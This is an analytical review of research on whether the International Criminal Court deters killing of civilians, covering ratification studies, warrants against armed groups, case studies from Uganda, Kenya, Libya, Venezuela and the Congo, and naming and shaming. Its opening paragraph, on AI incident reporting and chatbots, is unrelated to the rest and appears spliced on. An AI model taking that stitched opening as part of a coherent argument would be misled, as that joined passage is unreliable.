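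The state AI laws will complicate the counts further, because a new duty to report can raise the number of known incidents even while the true number falls. For self-driving cars, researchers can divide compulsory reports by the distance driven, which measures safety much better than a raw count does. It is much less clear what to divide by for a general-purpose chatbot.

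## Has the ICC reduced the killing of civilians?

Most arguments about whether the ICC has reduced killing start from a 2016 study by Jo and Simmons, who asked whether governments and rebels kill fewer civilians when the court can prosecute them. They concluded, with qualifications, that governments and some rebels do. Within a year, a mistake found in their data had weakened the finding about rebels.

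The study covers 1989 to 2011 and includes 264 rebel groups and 101 countries that had at least one civil war after 1945. Jo and Simmons left out countries with no such history because a peaceful country that stays peaceful provides no evidence about deterrence. During the study period, 52 of the 101 countries ratified the Rome Statute.

The outcome is the number of civilians that government forces or a rebel group deliberately killed each year, according to media reports. It excludes deaths in crossfire. The dataset leaves out cases with fewer than about 25 deaths, so a government that killed 20 people is recorded the same as one that killed nobody. Governments killed an average of 34 civilians a year, excluding the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and rebel groups killed an average of 83. Governments reached the threshold of about 25 deaths in only 27% of the years with a civil war and 3% of the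 rest, or roughly one year in ten overall. The estimates for governments therefore depend heavily on about 230 of the 2,264 country-years in the study.

### Killings by governments

Jo and Simmons used a panel regression that controlled for democracy, the rule of law, whether a civil war was under way and how many civilians the rebels were killing. Expected killings by governments that had ratified the court's statute were 0.531 times those of similar governments that had not, or about 53 deaths for every 100, with a margin of error from roughly 32 to 89. Even if ratification caused the whole difference, the effect could be very large or fairly small.

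Changes in national law were also associated with fewer killings. Jo and Simmons scored each country from 0, for no domestic law on international crimes, to 3, for substantial reform, and each one-point increase was associated with 39% fewer expected killings. Ratification predicted these reforms much better than democracy or the rule of law did, which fits the principle of complementarity.

The court's own activity also seemed to have an effect. For each year, Jo and Simmons counted the preliminary examinations, investigations and warrants that the prosecutor had announced, averaged over three years. One more action a year multiplied government killings by 0.570. But the count is worldwide, so it is the same for every country in a given year. That fits general deterrence, in which a commander in Colombia learns from a warrant in Sudan, but anything else that changed worldwide as the court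 got busier could produce the same result. Jo and Simmons also include a separate control for each year, but those controls already account for everything that all countries share in that year, leaving no variation for a worldwide count to explain. This estimate is therefore much less reliable than the one for ratification.

Jo and Simmons tested social deterrence by asking whether ratification mattered more in countries that depended on aid. Their estimates imply that ratification multiplies killings by

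exp(0.108 − 0.074A)

where A grows with a country's economic aid per head and with its coverage in the *New York Times*, which stands in for donors' interest. When A is 0, ratification multiplies killings by 1.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. When A is 10 the figure is 0.53, and when A is 20 it is 0.25. Aid without ratification made little difference either. The pattern fits a government that fears for its aid once it has publicly accepted the rule against killing civilians.

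The pattern for local human rights groups was similar but weaker. In countries that had ratified, killings fell as the number of groups grew, while in other countries the number made almost no difference. Jo and Simmons estimate that each additional group saved between three and six lives a year in a member state. But their coefficients imply a cut of about 2% per group, which is less than one life a year for a government that kills 34 civilians, the average. The larger estimate probably uses an average that includes Rwanda in 1994, which is 230 instead of 34.

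Both results rest on incomplete data. The aid figures stop in 2004, two years after the court opened, and the counts of human rights groups cover only 1998 to 2007. Jo and Simmons filled the gaps with statistical estimates, so the study's figures for aid dependence are estimates for most of the years when the court was open.

### Killings by rebels

Rebels don't sign treaties, and many hide where nobody can arrest them, so Jo and Simmons expected the court to influence them less than it influences governments. In the original article, ratification and national law reform had no clear effect on rebel killings, but court actions reduced them by about 17%.

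Michael Broache, a political scientist at the University of Tampa, then found that the rebel data contained duplicate rows. Removing them cut the number of observations from 2,196 to 1,396. Jo and Simmons published a correction in May 2017, which did not change the results for governments. Both sets of results appear below, converted from coefficients into the number of killings expected where there would otherwise be 100.

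| | Governments | Rebels, original | Rebels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country has ratified | 53 | 133 (no clear effect) | 171 |
| One more court action a year | 57 | 83 | 89 (borderline) |
| One step of national law reform | 61 | 115 (no clear effect) | 93 (no clear effect) |

"Borderline" means that chance would produce a result this strong 5 to 10 percent of the time if court actions had no effect. Jo and Simmons accept that the evidence of the court deterring rebels is now marginal, and that the link between ratification and more killing by rebels contradicts their theory.

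The correction is also relevant to rebels who want their own state and so should care about foreign opinion. The original article estimated that if a disciplined group of these rebels would have killed 100 civilians before the court opened, it would kill 82 afterwards. That result was not statistically significant in either the original or the corrected version. The best predictors of rebel killing were the group's strength relative to the government and how many civilians the government itself was killing.

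Ratification might lead rebels to kill more civilians if commanders who fear arrest decide they have nothing to lose. Alternatively, some governments may ratify because they face brutal rebels whom they want the court to prosecute. Ratification and rebel killings of civilians would then rise together even if the court had no influence on the rebels. *The Politics of Punishment* (Johns and Parente, 2022) argues that international rules can burden a dictator's armed opponents more than the dictator, because the rules apply to both but the dictator can limit how they are enforced.

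### Did joining the court cause the fall?

The same suspicion applies to the result for governments. In May 2015, while the study was still a working paper, *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later* (Vinjamuri and Snyder, 2015) argued that Jo and Simmons had greatly overstated the court's effect. The working paper estimated that government killings fell by 60% after ratification and that court actions reduced rebel killings by 30%. The published figures were 47% and 17%, and the correction reduced the figure for rebels to 11%. In OpenGlobalRights' *Running the numbers on ICC deterrence*, Jo and Simmons had said that exact percentages would vary with the model and the data, and that what mattered was whether the court deters at all and under what conditions.

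Vinjamuri and Snyder object mainly that states choose whether to join the court. A regime that expects to need massacres to survive has good reason to stay out, and most of the states that committed the largest atrocities in these years, such as Sudan, Syria and Sri Lanka, did stay out. A government that never intended to kill civilians loses nothing by joining. Others may join to please donors, or because they think the court will pursue only the rebels. Many researchers suspect that Uganda's government invited the court to pursue the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) in return for not being pursued itself.

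They also point out that, as Jo and Simmons acknowledge, killings in many of the joining countries had already fallen in the year or so before ratification. Suppose a government killed 100 civilians a year, then 60 in the year before it joined, then 50 a year as a member. Its yearly killings as a member are 42% lower than the average for the three years before it joined, but only 17% lower than in the last of those years. The court can normally try only crimes committed after a country joins, so fear of prosecution is a poor explanation for a fall that came earlier.

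Jo and Simmons thought the greatest threat to their conclusion was that a government in the middle of liberal reform might both join the court and rein in its army. They therefore matched countries that ratified with similar ones that didn't, and got much the same results as before. They also tried an instrumental variable, something that makes countries more likely to ratify but affects killing only through ratification. Good instruments are hard to find, because most things that draw a government towards the court, such as reliance on democratic donors, could also restrain its army directly.

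Jo and Simmons then tried to measure each country's underlying attitude to peace and justice. For peace they used its record of accepting peacekeepers and granting amnesties, and for justice its record of human rights trials and truth commissions. After controlling for these, they still estimated that ratification reduced government killings by 40%, though this result was of borderline statistical significance, and the effect of national law reform was no longer significant. They also checked whether wars had become less bloody in general, but found only a slight downward trend in battle deaths over the period.

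These checks rule out the simplest version of the objection, that ratifying countries were already more democratic or more peaceful, but they don't account for governments' private intentions. According to Vinjamuri and Snyder, matching can't show whether a regime thinks it has its opponents under control, and so doesn't need massacres, or whether it expects to enlist the court against them. Jo and Simmons concede that matching doesn't completely solve the problem.

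The objection may be weaker than Vinjamuri and Snyder think, though. They accept that the court might help stop reforming governments from backsliding. But if a government with a history of massacres refrains from another because the court could now prosecute it, the court has deterred it. The dispute is over how many of these governments would have gone back to killing if they had not joined the court, and no comparison in the study can settle that. It is reasonable to conclude that ratifying governments killed fewer civilians, and that the court probably caused some of the 47% difference, but much less than all of it.

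### Wider abuse, and three countries up close

Counting only deaths could miss a government that switches from killing to torture. *In the Shadow of the International Criminal Court* (Appel 2018) covers human rights abuses more broadly and finds that leaders of countries that had ratified the Rome Statute committed fewer of them than other leaders. The result held under several statistical methods meant to address problems such as selection. In Appel's theory, an ICC investigation can harm a government long before any trial, which makes abuse less attractive from the start.

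This makes it less likely that governments replaced killing with other abuses on a large scale. But Appel also compares countries that chose to join with countries that didn't, so the study is only partly independent of Jo and Simmons's. If a hidden decision to reform explains both ratification and fewer killings, it could also explain less abuse overall.

Libya avoids this problem because it never joined the court. The Security Council referred the situation there to the court in February 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi's forces had fired on protesters. Hillebrecht (2016), in *The Deterrent Effects of the International Criminal Court*, used counts of violent events to test whether attacks on civilians during the crisis fell as the court became involved, and found that its involvement had a "dampening effect". As Dancy describes the results, violence fell immediately after the court issued statements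 and arrest warrants.

Timing matters a great deal when a study follows a single country from day to day. NATO began bombing Gaddafi's forces in March 2011, the same month the prosecutor opened the investigation, and air strikes also give forces a reason to stop shelling a town. Any deterrence was also limited, since the war continued until rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Vinjamuri and Snyder count Libya as a failure, and Jo and Simmons themselves list it among the countries where the court had little effect. A warrant could still have prevented some attacks without persuading anyone to stop fighting. Dancy also cites work by James Meernik, who used the same database as Hillebrecht and found that deadly repression of human rights protests had increased over time in several countries under ICC investigation.

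Jo, Simmons and Mitch Radtke tracked violence in Uganda month by month. The LRA's attacks rose sharply after Uganda joined the court, then fell once the investigation began in February 2004. Jo and Simmons say the fall was not caused by villagers fleeing, the LRA moving to another country or a lull in the fighting. The court later issued warrants for the LRA's leaders. Vinjamuri and Snyder attribute the dip in attacks that followed to the LRA's military defeats and its loss of support and shelter in Sudan. The LRA regrouped in the Congo and resumed its attacks on civilians there.

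Evidence from Kenya also suggests that joining the court matters less than what the court does afterward. According to Dancy's review, ratification had little visible effect on violence by state agents, but repression and killing fell after the court opened an investigation.

### Do arrest warrants restrain armed groups?

In Uganda, the loss of Sudanese support seemed to be an alternative explanation to the court's influence. *Justice v. The Terminator*, by Jo, Simmons and Park, treats such a loss as one of the ways a warrant could work. Armed groups depend on foreign governments, the sale of goods such as diamonds or drugs, and local people. A warrant publicly labels a group's leader a suspected war criminal, which makes it harder for a foreign government to keep sending weapons. A group with few other sources of support then either can't fight as before or has to win over local people,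 and both should lead it to kill fewer civilians. A group with rich sponsors can ignore the warrant.

Jo, Simmons and Park followed 385 armed groups from 1989 to 2019. The court issued warrants for members of only six of them. The researchers scored the strength of each group's support by combining 55 measures, such as whether a foreign state supplied troops or whether the group smuggled gold. They then used matching and difference-in-differences to compare the groups with warrants to similar groups without them.

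In the year of the warrant, outside support fell by about 0.27 standard deviations relative to the matched groups, and in the next year the gap grew to about 0.55. The gap then shrank and had reversed by the fourth year. Income from natural resources fell much less, by about 0.1. Jo, Simmons and Park suggest that this is because a foreign state can stop its aid fairly quickly, while someone will always buy diamonds.

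Of the six groups, only the LRA and the FDLR, a mainly Hutu group from Rwanda that fights in the eastern Congo, had long enough records for this test. Jo and colleagues had 36 comparison groups for the LRA but only 4 for the FDLR. They also describe the FDLR as having no apparent state sponsor, so it had little foreign support to lose. The fall in outside support therefore probably mostly reflects Sudan withdrawing its help from the LRA, and it is unclear whether the warrants caused Sudan to do so.

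The test on killings covers five groups in the month of the warrant and the twelve months after it. Among groups with weak support, a warrant was associated with about nine fewer civilian deaths a month for the first five months, and about 65 fewer over the whole period. Among groups with strong support, deaths rose by about four a month at first, and by about 26 in all. The effects are modest, the reduction is statistically borderline, and splitting five groups by strength of support leaves very few in each category.

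One of the five also has the wrong date. Jo and colleagues count the CNDP, a Congolese rebel group in which Ntaganda served, as under warrant from August 2006, but the court kept that warrant secret until April 2008, after the test period had ended. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the same warrant to check their method, reasoning that a secret warrant should have had no effect.

### Two armed groups in the Congo

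Jo, Simmons and Park then look more closely at two groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which lets them hold many national conditions constant. They use an interrupted time series for each.

The strong group is the Rwandan-backed M23, which Ntaganda and other former CNDP fighters formed in 2012. The court issued a second, public warrant for Ntaganda that July. From then until February 2013, M23 killed about 20 more civilians a month than its earlier trend implied. But M23 had existed for only about four months before the warrant, so there was hardly any earlier trend to project. A new rebellion gaining ground might well have killed more people in those months even without the warrant.

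The United States and the European Union then cut aid to Rwanda, and in March 2013 the UN authorised a combat brigade to fight M23. Ntaganda surrendered at the American embassy in Rwanda that month. Killings rose in May and June but later subsided, and Jo and colleagues estimate that the surrender saved about two lives a month. Their model allows for the UN troops and some other events, but they admit that these causes are hard to separate.

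The result contradicts an example in Jo and Simmons's earlier article, which suggested that M23 had restrained its fighters after the court convicted another Congolese rebel leader, Thomas Lubanga, in 2012. Research by Broache, which Dancy cites, agrees better with the later paper. It associates Lubanga's conviction with more atrocities and more recruitment of children, and Ntaganda's surrender with less violence.

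For the FDLR, the weak group, Jo, Simmons and Park estimate that a 2010 warrant for its executive secretary, Callixte Mbarushimana, saved about 35 lives. French police arrested him that October, and ICC judges threw out the charges in December 2011. The estimate depends on a projection from very high violence in 2009, just after the Congolese and Rwandan armies jointly attacked the group. Violence that peaks during an offensive often falls afterwards, whether or not a court acts. Jo, Simmons and Park call the result tentative. They think the arrest worked by removing a leader from the war zone, but he was in France when police found him.

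### Whom the court seems to restrain

The evidence that the ICC has reduced the killing of civilians is strongest for governments that have a history of civil war, have joined the court and rely on foreign donors. They kill fewer civilians than similar governments outside the court, and the court probably accounts for at least some of the difference. Ratification alone may do little. Its apparent effect disappears where no donor is paying attention, but gaps in the aid data make that finding less certain.

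The evidence on armed groups is much more limited. Evidence from a handful of groups, mostly in central Africa, suggests that a warrant can reduce killing by a group that already lacks support, but may temporarily increase it when the group's leader has a powerful sponsor. The corrected 2016 data provide no evidence that a government's ratification restrains the rebels it is fighting.

The threat of prosecution is probably least likely to restrain leaders who think they must kill to survive. *Effective Threat Ineffective Action* (2026) summarises Kate Cronin-Furman's argument that those who order atrocities for tactical reasons have too much at stake to be deterred by it. In the inequality, G is too large. Studies of ratification provide little evidence about such leaders because most of their countries never joined the court.

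Where the court did seem to work, foreign governments usually played a large part, either by making aid depend on a government's conduct or by cutting off a rebel group's sponsor. None of these studies compares an ICC warrant with an equally prominent accusation from a body without legal power, so they can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of the publicity.

Any effect is also fragile because it depends on foreign governments. M23 took up arms again in 2021, two years after the court convicted Ntaganda. According to Jo and colleagues, Rwanda still supports armed groups in the eastern Congo. Britain paused some aid to Rwanda, and in February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions over Rwanda's links with M23. But donors did nothing comparable to the aid cuts of 2012, and the violence continued.

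## When has the ICC failed to deter, or made things worse?

In *Do International Criminal Tribunals Deter or Exacerbate Humanitarian Atrocities?*, Ku and Nzelibe (2006) argued that the prospect of an international trial adds almost nothing to the severe risks that violent politicians in weak states already face. Nobody has a complete list of people who have committed atrocities, so they studied Africans who took part in coups or coup plots between 1955 and 2003. Of 785 participants, 28% were executed, were murdered or died in prison, and another 19% went to prison and survived. Among those whose coups failed, 35% died. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the ICC opened one of its first investigations, 57% of all participants died.

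An international court has no death penalty and tries few people. The UN tribunal for Rwanda expected to finish at most 70 trials, while Rwanda's government at one point counted 130,000 offenders, so the chance of a trial was about 1 in 1,900. Ku and Nzelibe conclude that a remote chance of prison in Europe won't stop people who accept a one-in-three risk of death to seek power.

The figures are rough. When participants in the same coup met different fates, Ku and Nzelibe recorded the worst one, which exaggerates the danger. They also left out what later happened to plotters who succeeded, such as Samuel Doe of Liberia, which understates it. They concede that many coups involve no atrocities, and that better data might one day show that prosecutions deter.

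There is a bigger problem. These people died because they lost, and most would have died whether or not they had killed civilians. The inequality in its simple form hides this, because it assumes that an actor who refrains faces no punishment. Without that assumption, an actor refrains when

(p₁ − p₀)(L + S) > G

where p₁ is the chance of paying the costs after committing the violation and p₀ is the chance of paying them anyway. A plotter who faces a 35% chance of death with or without a massacre has p₁ − p₀ = 0, so that danger does nothing to protect villagers. An ICC trial is much less likely, but only people who commit atrocities should have to fear one. A small threat that depends on conduct can deter more than a large one that doesn't.

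People who join coups may take the risk because they value power so highly, and they may have much less to gain from a particular massacre, though Ku and Nzelibe could still be right that such people tend to discount all danger.

### Leaders with too much at stake

That reply fails when leaders use massacres to win or keep power. Cronin-Furman (2013) thinks such leaders have too much at stake for a trial to deter them, and complained in *Managing expectations* that claims about prosecutions preventing atrocities had gone largely unexamined.

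Under this argument, the ICC could still deter other people. A commander who lets soldiers loot and rape may gain little from it, so a modest risk of prosecution might be enough to make the commander discipline them. A president also needs officers to give the orders for a massacre on the ground, and they usually gain less from it than the president does and face legal risks of their own. In 2002, according to Dancy, the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum called together ninety of his commanders to explain that the ICC might one day prosecute them. This is evidence that the threat of prosecution can reach lower ranks, but not that anyone behaved better as a result.

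### Could prosecution encourage violence?

Frédéric Mégret's *The anti-deterrence hypothesis* (2021) considers whether international justice might cause some crime. Suspects may commit further violence, imperfect justice may reveal the court's weaknesses and provoke a backlash, and the public may come to see the accused as romantic outlaws. Mégret thinks the significance of these effects is hard to gauge, but there are plausible examples of each.

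After the ICC convicted Thomas Lubanga in March 2012, the court, the American embassy and human rights groups repeated their calls for the arrest of Ntaganda, who had once served under Lubanga. Rumours spread that the UN was about to seize Ntaganda. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Beyond deterrence*, the rumours were probably false, but Ntaganda and other former rebel officers held a series of meetings. Some reported attendees said he encouraged a new revolt there, apparently because he feared arrest. The rebellion that followed became M23. His warrant had already been public for four years, so the change in 2012 was that arrest seemed more likely.

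Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, kept travelling abroad after the ICC issued warrants against him for genocide and other crimes, and Just Security describes him as daring even member states to arrest him. Each safe return gave other leaders a reason to lower their own estimate of p. Dancy also cites research on two outlaws, the Serb politicians Radovan Karadžić and Vojislav Šešelj, whose trials at the UN's Yugoslav tribunal gave them a platform and helped create a "war criminal cult". Statistical evidence of harm is thinner. Dancy cites one study, by Michael Broache and Juhi Kore, which found that ICC interventions may have made sexual violence by government forces worse, but offered no general theory of why.

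Jo and Simmons complain that critics call the court both toothless and dangerous, and Dancy makes a similar point about two Americans. In 2001 John Bolton mocked the idea that "bewigged judges in The Hague will succeed where cold steel has failed", and Henry Kissinger warned the same year of a "tyranny of judges". Dancy asks why they campaigned against international justice if neither man feared it.

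It is fair to ask critics such as Bolton and Kissinger how the ICC can be both toothless and harmful, but its effect can differ from one leader to another. The court can worry officials who like to travel and have little to gain from atrocities, while leaving a dictator unmoved. It can also keep a leader fighting who might otherwise have gone into exile, or give one who is still in office a reason for more repression. Suppose a president already under investigation has a 0.1 chance of trial if he crushes the opposition and stays in office, and a 0.5 chance if he lets it win. If a trial would mean a loss of 400 to him, crushing the opposition cuts his expected loss from 200 to 40, so the court adds 160 to what he gains from repression. A court that could impose no penalty would add nothing, so critics do contradict themselves if they call the court both toothless and harmful in its effect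 on the same leader at the same time.

### Longer wars

Prorok (2017) found that ICC involvement, whether an examination, an investigation or a warrant, can prolong civil wars when leaders face little risk of punishment at home.

In Just Security, Prorok explains how this could happen. Peace talks are already dangerous for leaders. Assassins killed the Kurdish leader Abdul Rahman Ghassemlou during talks with Iranian officials in 1989. An ICC warrant adds the fear that mediators will help with an arrest, and it makes amnesties less valuable. When Uganda's president offered the leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army an amnesty in 2006, an ICC spokesperson replied that Uganda was still "under obligation" to help with the investigation and arrests. The rebels kept asking the court to drop the case before they would settle.

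The threat at home matters because it is usually much worse than the threat of an ICC trial. Suppose peace would bring one leader a 50% chance of execution, a loss of 1,000, and bring another no domestic danger. A 10% chance of an ICC trial, a loss of 400, raises the first leader's expected loss from 500 to 540, which hardly affects the decision. It raises the second leader's from nothing to 40, which could matter if that leader only slightly preferred peace to war. This applies Ku and Nzelibe's argument to a different setting. When domestic dangers are large, the prospect of an ICC trial has little effect, good or bad.

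In extreme cases, the court's mildness attracts suspects. Prorok notes that Ntaganda surrendered in 2013 when infighting within M23 threatened his life, and that Ali Kushayb, a militia leader from Darfur, surrendered in 2020 after his protector, Bashir, lost power. ICC custody may have been the safest option for both men.

Payam Akhavan, a law professor, complained in *Are International Criminal Tribunals a Disincentive to Peace?* that sceptics had failed to show that tribunals impede peace. Prorok's study gives some evidence that they do, but its result may reflect a selection effect, since the court goes where atrocities are worst and those wars may be the hardest to settle. Leaders who are safe at home are also often strong enough to keep fighting whatever the court does. By 2013 the court had opened investigations in only eight situations, so a few wars that were hard to end could strongly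 influence the result.

Even if the court prolongs some wars, it might prevent others from starting. Dancy counts 71 new civil conflicts in member states between 1998 and 2020, or 3.3% of the years in which those countries were members. In non-member states there were 136, or 6.1%. The gap may exist because peaceful countries are more willing to join, and Dancy says the pattern needs much more scrutiny.

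### Kenya before, during and after the prosecutions

Kenya is a useful test because the court's involvement there went from a treaty signature to charges against the country's most powerful politicians. Dutton and Alleblas studied the whole sequence, partly through interviews in Nairobi in 2015 with former officials, journalists, academics and civil society leaders. They summarize their results in *Lessons from Kenya*, published by OpenGlobalRights.

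Kenya ratified the Rome Statute in 2005. After the presidential election of December 2007, ethnic violence organised by politicians killed more than 1,000 people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. Former government advisers told Dutton and Alleblas that when Kenya ratified, its leaders hadn't realised the court could try them. Another interviewee said Kenyans expected it to deal only with "the worst of the worst", which few thought included them. Dutton and Alleblas also found no sign that Kenya's leaders feared losing foreign aid and trade, although by Jo and Simmons's reasoning they should have, because the country relied on both.

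The prosecutor then brought cases against six Kenyans, and the election of 2013 was relatively peaceful. An ICC judge had warned that the court might issue arrest warrants if candidates preached hatred, and if that warning helped keep the peace, it was deterrence in the ordinary sense. Two of the six, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, had been on opposite sides in 2007 but ran together in 2013, reportedly in part to defeat the court. Their alliance may have calmed the groups that had fought each other. If so, the court made the election safer by uniting the accused against it.

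The accused also used the charges politically. They campaigned against "foreign intervention", which helped them win, according to research that Dancy cites. This fits Mégret's worry about backlash. openDemocracy's *The ICC's deterrent impact* argues that the case against Kenyatta was doomed once he won, because as president he could obstruct it. The prosecutor later dropped the charges.

Other abuses replaced violence in the streets. Reports suggest that while politicians called for peace, they or their allies were bribing and threatening potential witnesses, making some disappear and perhaps killing others. This looks like displacement, since a witness's disappearance attracts much less attention than street violence.

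Dutton and Alleblas found no lasting change in Kenya. The government lobbied the UN and the African Union to stop the ICC cases, and Kenya's own courts tried only a handful of low-level offenders. Kenyatta indicated in his 2015 State of the Nation address that the government wouldn't pursue the rest. Several interviewees doubted that the next election would be peaceful. Interviews are a weak guide to what leaders thought ten years earlier, and a study of one country can't show how often this happens. But Kenya's case is hard to reconcile with the idea that joining the court is enough to restrain a government.

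### The threat of action and action itself in Venezuela

If a threat works only while restraint can still avert the punishment, the ICC should have more influence before it acts than after. *Effective Threat Ineffective Action* tests this in Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, using data on 14,590 killings by the security forces between 2016 and 2024. It compares weekly killings just before and just after two dates. The first is 27 September 2018, when Argentina, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Peru asked the ICC prosecutor to investigate. The second is 14 December 2020, when the prosecutor concluded that crimes against humanity had probably taken place.

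At the first date, killings by forces under the president's command fell about 11 a week below the expected 36, a 32% drop, with a margin of error of roughly 2 to 21 killings. Killings by local forces, whose commanders had less to fear from the court, didn't clearly change. At the second date, killings by the national forces did not drop. The authors argue that in 2018 the government could still hope to avoid an investigation by behaving better. In 2019 it used force to survive a challenge from the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, and by late 2020 its members expected to stand trial only if they lost power.

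The 2018 result holds up fairly well. There was no drop at false dates six months earlier or later, and leaving out 2019, the year of the Guaidó crisis, gave a similar but less certain estimate. But this kind of comparison can't rule out that another change in the same weeks caused the drop.

The comparison between the two dates is much weaker evidence. By December 2020, the national forces were killing only about 7 people a week, roughly a fifth of the earlier figure. That left far less room for another drop, and a small one would have been hard to detect. The low figure also fits poorly with the claim that the government had by then committed itself to harsher repression, although it could have repressed people in ways other than killing them. So the study gives moderate support to the idea that an early threat can work, but little support to the idea that formal action doesn't work.

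### Governments that invite the court in

In January 2004 the ICC prosecutor announced at a press conference in London that he was examining crimes in Uganda. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, stood beside him. Museveni had asked for the investigation, though his own army had committed international crimes in the region. Johns and Parente argue that the court's procedures give governments like Museveni's an advantage over their opponents.

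A member state that refers its own territory to the court can suggest which places, dates and crimes the prosecutor should look at, and the prosecutor then doesn't need the judges' permission to investigate. Rebels can only send in a complaint, which gives them neither advantage. Investigators also need the government for travel permits, translators, witnesses' addresses and witness protection. A dictator can withhold any of these when the evidence implicates his government.

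The Central African Republic has twice asked the court to investigate the government's opponents. Neither request covered the atrocities that government forces committed between 2005 and 2008, and in 2008 the country's parliament passed an amnesty for them.

In their statistical tests, Johns and Parente find that dictators are most likely to join the court when they face strong opponents. After joining, they are less likely to commit violence and more likely to stay in power. This complicates the last section's account, because fewer deaths in a member state may partly reflect a dictator who needs less violence now that the court threatens rivals. The civilians who survive benefit either way, but they may live under the dictator for longer.

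Ku and Nzelibe expected a further harm, that politicians who can leave hard cases to an international court would neglect their own courts. The evidence so far points the other way. OpenGlobalRights' *The ICC's deterrent impact* reports research by Geoff Dancy and Florencia Montal, who found that countries under ICC investigation had on average three times as many domestic prosecutions of low-level state agents for human rights violations as other countries. The ICC may have prompted some of these prosecutions, since campaigners can press judges harder while a country is getting international attention. But countries under investigation also have more crimes to prosecute, so the ratio overstates the ICC's effect.

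### What the court's troubles do to the threat

Would-be offenders have to judge whether the court will still be able to try anyone in a few years. In August 2026 the United States sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior lawyer, as Massoud reported in *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer* (2026). On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the stated reason was the court's jurisdiction over crimes by Americans abroad. AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio promising to dismantle the court "piece by piece".

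The sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027. Van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, reported that they could cripple the court's work. The court's members were meeting from 30 November to discuss how to delay or soften them. Three of its judges are suing the American government over earlier sanctions on them personally, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Any effect on violence is still a prediction. A commander who expects the court to run out of money or staff will lower p, even if no judge drops a case.

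States have enforced the court's recent warrants inconsistently. In January 2025 Italy detained Osama Njeem, a Libyan wanted over crimes at Mitiga Prison, and flew him home two days later. That July, Germany arrested Khaled El Hishri, wanted over crimes at the same prison, and later handed him over. In March 2025 the Philippines flew Rodrigo Duterte to The Hague on the day of his arrest, but by then his family had fallen out with his successor's. The next month Hungary welcomed Benjamin Netanyahu despite the court's warrant for him. The risk of arrest seems to depend heavily on a suspect's allies and on who governs at home, which gives a leader who fears prosecution one more reason not to leave office.

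One writer in Just Security thinks the confrontation with Washington alone is not enough to show that the court is in decline, and argues that law-abiding states can still use it to increase the consequences a powerful country faces for aggression. That depends on those states remaining members. Withdrawal takes effect a year after a government gives notice. Leaders of the five departing countries will, like Duterte, still risk trial for crimes committed before that date, however they behave afterward. Later crimes will not add to that risk unless the Security Council or a later government restores the court's jurisdiction.

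## Does naming and shaming work without a court?

Studies of the ICC can't separate the effect of publicity from that of legal threat, but campaign groups, magazines and UN bodies often condemn governments without any power to try the people responsible. In 2008 Hafner-Burton published the first worldwide statistical study of how governments respond to such condemnation, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000.

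Hafner-Burton gave each country a yearly score from 0 to 3 for how many of three sources criticised it: Amnesty International, *The Economist* and *Newsweek* (counted as one source), and the UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of member governments that the Human Rights Council replaced in 2006. Hafner-Burton then compared this score with abuse in the following year, allowing for wealth, population, war, democracy, treaty membership and earlier abuse. The study uses two measures of abuse: CIRI's nine-level scale, for state terror, and the research group Freedom House's seven-level political rights scale, which reflects matters such as whether elections are fair.

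Each extra source of condemnation was associated with 0.055 points more terror and 0.019 points less abuse of political rights. Both differences are tiny and could easily be due to chance. Torture and disappearances rose more clearly, but by less than 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Five years after condemnation the differences were larger, with terror 0.206 points higher and abuse of political rights 0.071 points lower. After ten years, neither difference was clear.

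The condemned governments may already have been getting worse, although condemnation doesn't follow the severity of abuse very closely. Of the eleven countries with the worst possible terror score in 2000, only China, Russia and Sierra Leone were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which also included Britain and the United States. Hafner-Burton also ran an instrumental variables test for terror, which used the size of a country's army and how often it skipped votes in the UN General Assembly to predict how much criticism it would attract. The estimate stayed positive but was far from statistically significant, and a large army could easily affect repression directly.

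After a campaign, investigators may also record torture that nobody would have noticed before. A government might use more terror after condemnation than before, but less than it would have used if nobody had been watching. Hafner-Burton's example is the Israeli army's restraint during the Palestinian intifada. The study is good evidence that condemnation rarely ends violent abuse, but weak evidence that it makes the abuse worse.

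### When other people add pressure

Murdie and Davis argued in *Shaming and Blaming* that condemnation works only if someone else is also pressing the government. They used Reuters news reports to record events such as Human Rights Watch demanding action from the government of Macedonia on 1 November 2001. The data cover more than 400 human rights organisations and about 130 countries between 1992 and 2004.

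OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*, a summary of the study for general readers, reports that condemnation alone brought no improvement. Governments treated people less violently when condemnation coincided with a strong presence of human rights groups inside the country, or with pressure from third parties such as foreign governments and international organisations. Third parties mattered more, and if they paid enough attention, improvement was likely even in countries with no local human rights groups.

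This is hard to reconcile with Hafner-Burton's results. A country with a score of 3 had drawn criticism from Amnesty, the press and the UN in the same year. That is close to the combined pressure Murdie and Davis recommend, but Hafner-Burton found no fall in terror as the score rose. One possible reason is that Murdie and Davis's third parties include foreign governments, which can cut aid or trade, while the UN Commission could only pass a resolution. Hafner-Burton's method also assumes that going from no critics to one has the same effect as going from two to three, which could hide a benefit that appears only when all three criticize a country.

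Selection may also explain part of Murdie and Davis's result. Foreign governments may prefer to join campaigns against regimes that already look ready to give way, in which case the improvement attributed to their pressure would have happened anyway.

Franklin (2008), in *Shame on You*, examined 873 challenges to the governments of seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995 to test whether governments criticized over human rights treated later challengers less harshly. They did if the country had relatively strong economic ties to other countries, but the restraint lasted less than six months.

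Such a short effect may partly explain why the larger studies disagree. If Amnesty condemns a government in March and the police commit fewer abuses until August, a study that compares the condemnation with the next year's abuse will miss the effect.

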